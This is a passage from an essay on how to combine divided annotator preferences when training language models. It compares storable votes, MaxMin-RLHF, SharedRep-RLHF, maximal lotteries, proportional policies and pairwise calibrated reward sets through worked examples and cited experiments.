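Reward modelling could undo the benefit of a proportional rule. Suppose the ten issues are similar questions about family, and the developer records the majority's answer for seven and the minority's for three. The reward model is then trained on the same 70 to 30 mixture of labels as if one random annotator had judged each question. It scores the majority's answer higher on all ten, and a policy trained with a weak penalty will almost always give that answer. The minority keeps its three wins only if the reward model can distinguish those issues from the other seven, for example because they concern different subjects. Proportional rules therefore work better for votes on principles, or on the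 model's default for each subject, than for votes on individual responses.

### Saving votes for the issues that matter most

In the ten-issue example, the three annotators win the third issue whatever it is about, so they may use one of their wins on something as trivial as punctuation. Storable votes, which Casella and colleagues propose, let voters decide where to use their influence. Each voter gets one regular vote on each issue and the same stock of bonus votes, and can add any number of these to any regular vote. This also discourages voters from exaggerating how much they care about an issue, since any bonus votes they use on it leave fewer for the others.

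Casella and colleagues tested the system on students at three American universities. In most sessions, three voters opposed two others on two proposals, and each voter had two bonus votes. For each proposal, a computer drew a value from 1 to 100 for each voter, who earned that amount if her side won. Voters saw their value for the second proposal only after voting on the first. The minority, which would have won nothing under majority voting, won 22 to 26 per cent of the time when all members of a group had the same value for each proposal, and about 15 per cent when values differed within a group.

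The researchers measured how much total earnings improved on what random decisions would have produced, as a share of the largest possible improvement. When members of a group shared the same values, storable votes scored 2 percentage points higher than majority voting, so the minority's wins did not reduce total earnings. When values differed within groups, storable votes scored 10 points lower. A minority whose members care about the same issues therefore gains more from storable votes and reduces everyone else's earnings less.

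With a 70 to 30 split and only two issues, the minority can't win either issue if the majority coordinates. Seven voters, each with two regular and two bonus votes, have 28 votes in total, so they can put 14 on each issue. Three voters can put at most 9 on one issue, because each must use one regular vote on the other. In this version, a minority needs at least 40 per cent of the voters to have any chance against a majority that coordinates.

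Having more issues helps the minority. With ten issues and ten bonus votes each, seven voters who spread their votes evenly cast 14 on every issue. The three need 15 to win, which takes their 3 regular votes and 12 of their 30 bonus votes, so they can win two issues of their choice. Casella and colleagues prove that, if voters act strategically, a minority of at least two always has some chance of winning when there are more issues than majority members and everyone has enough bonus votes. Such a vote would suit ten proposed principles, but annotators paid to judge thousands of responses could hardly plan how to divide their bonus votes across all of them.

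### Methods that leave the majority in control

A more representative pool of annotators doesn't change the aggregation rule. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a method for selecting citizens' assemblies, a lottery that picks a panel matching the population on traits such as age, religion and education. They trained some models on the preferences of one panel of 145 people and others on everyone's preferences, weighted by each person's chance of selection.

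An AI judge then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions based on the 75 principles of Collective Constitutional AI. The model trained on the panel won 61.8 per cent of its comparisons with a model trained on the unweighted pool, and the model trained with weights won 52 per cent. The test provides little evidence about contested issues, because group-aware consensus had already removed principles that either opinion group failed to support.

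Suppose a minority makes up 30 per cent of the population but only 10 per cent of the annotators. Weighting raises the minority's share of the training signal to 30 per cent and shrinks the gap between the two answers' scores from 2.2 to 0.85. This corrects the underrepresentation, but the majority's answer still scores higher, so a policy trained with a weak penalty will almost never give the minority's answer. Sana and colleagues themselves note that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

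Some rules that involve chance don't help the group either. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend a rule that assigns each response a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in head-to-head votes. They show that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to produce responses that people prefer to any rival policy's, approximates this rule. If preferences among three responses form a symmetrical cycle, each gets a probability of one third. But if one response beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of 1.

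With two responses and a 70 to 30 split, a maximal lottery therefore always gives the majority's answer, as it would with a 51 to 49 split. The minority also loses its occasional advantage under the Borda count, where a compromise could beat the majority's favourite. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this an improvement because they want models to respect majority preferences.

### Training for the worst-off group

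MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and others introduced in 2024, aims directly at the group that does worst. The developer trains a separate reward model for each group u and then looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over u of [average of rᵤ(y) under π − β × distance of π from π₀]

Here rᵤ is group u's reward model, and the last term is the usual penalty for departing from the starting model π₀. Suppose each of two groups scores its preferred answer 1 and the other group's 0. Without the penalty, the best policy gives each answer half the time, because any other mixture would give one group an average score below one half. This is the even split in the first table, with an average win rate of 50 per cent.

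The result depends on comparing scores between groups, and a Bradley–Terry model alone doesn't make that possible. Adding 1 to all of the smaller group's scores wouldn't change the model's predictions. But the smaller group's average would then never fall below 1, so the larger group would count as the worst-off and the policy would always give the larger group's answer. A developer needs another reason to put the groups on a common scale.

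Small groups also supply little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority poorly when the minority supplied less than about 20 per cent of the annotations. MaxMin-RLHF protects a group only as well as the group's reward model captures its preferences, and a reward model trained on few comparisons can be badly wrong. SharedRep-RLHF instead uses the whole dataset to learn features that matter to everyone, and learns separately how much weight each group gives them.

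In a test on film reviews, a simulated majority wanted short text, and a simulated minority wanted text that was both short and positive. The table shows the minority's average score for the trained model's reviews. On the same scale, a policy trained on the true preferences scored 0.81.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
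| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 |

In a second test, on school mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF did better when the minority supplied 10 per cent of the data or less, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15 and 20 per cent. SharedRep-RLHF relies on preferences the groups share, which were for brevity in one test and correct answers in the other. If two groups share no preferences on family questions, it loses this advantage. The developer could instead collect more comparisons from the minority, since the problem is a shortage of data.

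### Answers in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each response a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Their method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. People who rank a response first prefer it to every rival, so they can't outnumber the people who choose it in its worst head-to-head comparison. Kim and colleagues take that lowest level of support, uᵢ, as an upper limit on the size of the group that ranks response i first, and set

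π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / Σuⱼ

With two responses and a 70 to 30 split, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3, so the policy gives the answers in those proportions. The method also matches the groups' sizes exactly in the earlier example, where 60 per cent of annotators ranked three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent ranked them B, C, A. The limits there are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, which everyone ranked below B.

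The limits can also be too high. Suppose 70 per cent rank the responses A, C, B and 30 per cent rank them B, C, A. A's limit is 0.7, and B and C each have a limit of 0.3, although nobody ranks C first. The policy chooses A 54 per cent of the time and B and C 23 per cent each, so B, the minority's favourite, gets less than the minority's 30 per cent share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pooled comparisons can always recover the true shares, because different populations can produce the same comparisons.

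The researchers tested the proportional policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. It recommended a film that people preferred to a random one 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for a policy trained by standard RLHF. But it gave every film a probability of at least about half the share of people who ranked it first, while RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance. The researchers then compared the method with direct preference optimization on a language model, using simulated annotators. When the questions were about favourite colours, the annotators preferred the proportional policy's answers to the original model's 62 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for direct preference optimization. In two tests with groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles, the proportional policy's rate was less than 1 percentage point lower than direct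 preference optimization's, though the gain in proportionality was slight in the expertise test. A developer can adjust the method to favour widely supported responses more strongly, but no setting can be proportional and also always choose a response that beats every other by a majority.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with several, each with a weight. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the combined weight of the reward models that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the family example, a reward model with a weight of 0.7 could score the advice about the user's plans higher, and another with a weight of 0.3 could score the advice about duty higher. The developer trains a policy on each reward model.

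This method needs several annotators for each item, but no record of who they were. The developer fits the first reward model to the shares of annotators on each side, trains each new one on the remaining errors, and adjusts the weights after each addition. Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets, measuring the squared difference between predicted and actual shares. A single reward model that always predicts the majority's choice has an error of 0.09 on a 70 to 30 split, because it predicts 100 per cent support where the true figure is 70. Sets of two to four reward models beat the lowest error any such single model could achieve.

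Without annotators' identities, however, the method can't distinguish a group that is always outvoted from different people being outvoted on different questions. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on questions about ageing parents and about lending money to a brother. One reward model should favour both minority answers if the same 30 per cent lose both times, but none should if different people lose each time. A set of reward models can match both splits in either case. It could therefore preserve each minority answer without containing any policy that gives a member of a persistent minority both of the answers she wants.

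Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, to avoid views that most annotators would strongly reject. This could also exclude the views of a persistent minority. With a perfectly calibrated set of reward models and two united groups, a cut-off of three times the lowest possible rate of disagreement would exclude any minority smaller than a quarter of the population. The measure is based on how often a reward model disagrees with people, so it doesn't distinguish harmful views from harmless but unpopular ones.

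### Objections to sharing out decisions

MaxMin-RLHF needs someone to decide who the groups are before it can protect them, and a developer could change its results by splitting or merging groups. Halpern and colleagues add that preferences vary with context, and that people with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply. Sequential Phragmén and storable votes don't need predefined groups. They use individuals' votes, so any set of people who agree can benefit.

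The developer still has to define the issues. If it asks seven questions about punctuation and one about family, a minority could receive its entire share of wins on punctuation. Storable votes reduce this problem, because voters can use their bonus votes on the one question about family. Annotators can also manipulate the results. Under Sequential Phragmén, an annotator can vote against an answer she likes but expects to win anyway, to avoid taking on load. Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule in this setting can rule out gains from misreporting, and that the order of the issues offers another way to influence the results.

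Very small groups are a problem mainly for rules that ignore group size. In the two-answer example, MaxMin-RLHF would give half of the replies to a group with 1 per cent of the population, if its reward model were accurate, and the average win rate would fall from 99 to 50 per cent. Group-aware consensus has the same problem, since even a very small cluster can block a principle. A proportional rule would give the 1 per cent group one contested issue in a hundred and guarantee it none in a set of ten.

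Some issues are hard to divide between groups because the decisions depend on one another. Suppose the minority wins a principle that answers should explain duties to parents, and the majority wins one that answers should never exceed two sentences. The model can hardly follow both well. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that many real issues are not separable, and suggest that people who vote on issues one at a time can take earlier results into account. A developer could also combine linked issues into packages, but this leaves fewer items to divide. With three packages, a group with 30 per cent of the voters would be entitled to 0.9 of a package, which the guarantee rounds down to zero.

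A proportional model might also seem inconsistent, and how serious this is depends on what the developer divides between the groups. If the minority wins three whole subjects, the model is consistent on each of them. If the model instead picks between two answers at random each time, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, a user who asks the same question twice will get conflicting advice 42 per cent of the time. Random variation may be welcome in stories or film recommendations, but someone deciding whether to move away from her parents needs reasons that don't change from day to day.

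Safety rules are the clearest case where sharing out decisions would be a mistake. If 5 per cent of annotators thought a model should help people make a dangerous virus, giving that answer 5 per cent of the time would be almost as bad as always giving it, since anyone could keep asking. A developer should settle such rules separately and share out only what remains. But a developer could avoid sharing anything by calling every difficult subject a safety matter. A narrower test would be whether an answer could seriously harm people other than the user. Under that test, advice about ageing parents would usually stay open to sharing. Halpern and colleagues suggest neutral answers or refusals for some highly contested subjects, but warn that frequent refusals make a model less useful and that answers that seem neutral can still be biased.

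### When each user can have a different answer

Many disagreements between annotators don't require a shared decision, because the model can give different users different answers. If it could always tell which advice a user wanted, both groups would win all ten contested issues, for an average win rate of 100 per cent. No rule that gives everyone the same answer can do this. Personalisation works best for tone, length and advice that mainly affects the person asking.

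In practice, the model has to learn what each user wants. If it guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time for everyone, the average is 80 per cent, compared with 70 under majority voting, but users who share the majority's view fall from 100 to 80 per cent. The model could instead give the majority's answer by default and switch when asked. The majority's users would then lose nothing, and if half of the minority's users asked, the average would be 85 per cent. The other half would still get advice they didn't want. Showing both answers would help them but make replies longer.

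The model must also be able to give the minority's answer well. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that language models instructed to adopt a viewpoint often produce inconsistent or stereotyped responses, which is one reason to train separate reward models. They also worry that fitting a model closely to each user could reinforce biases and create echo chambers. Offering a small number of policies would limit this risk, but a user whose views match none of them would still lack a model that reflects her views.

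Personalisation can't resolve a conflict when an answer affects other people. Whether a model should help a man secretly track his sister's phone depends on more than his preferences, even if many members of his group would approve. Personalisation also can't help when everyone must share one outcome, as in the earlier example of a hospital deciding which patients to treat first. The hospital could settle seven of ten questions about its waiting list the majority's way and three the minority's way, but a minority patient who loses on the question that determines her own treatment gains little from the three her group won.
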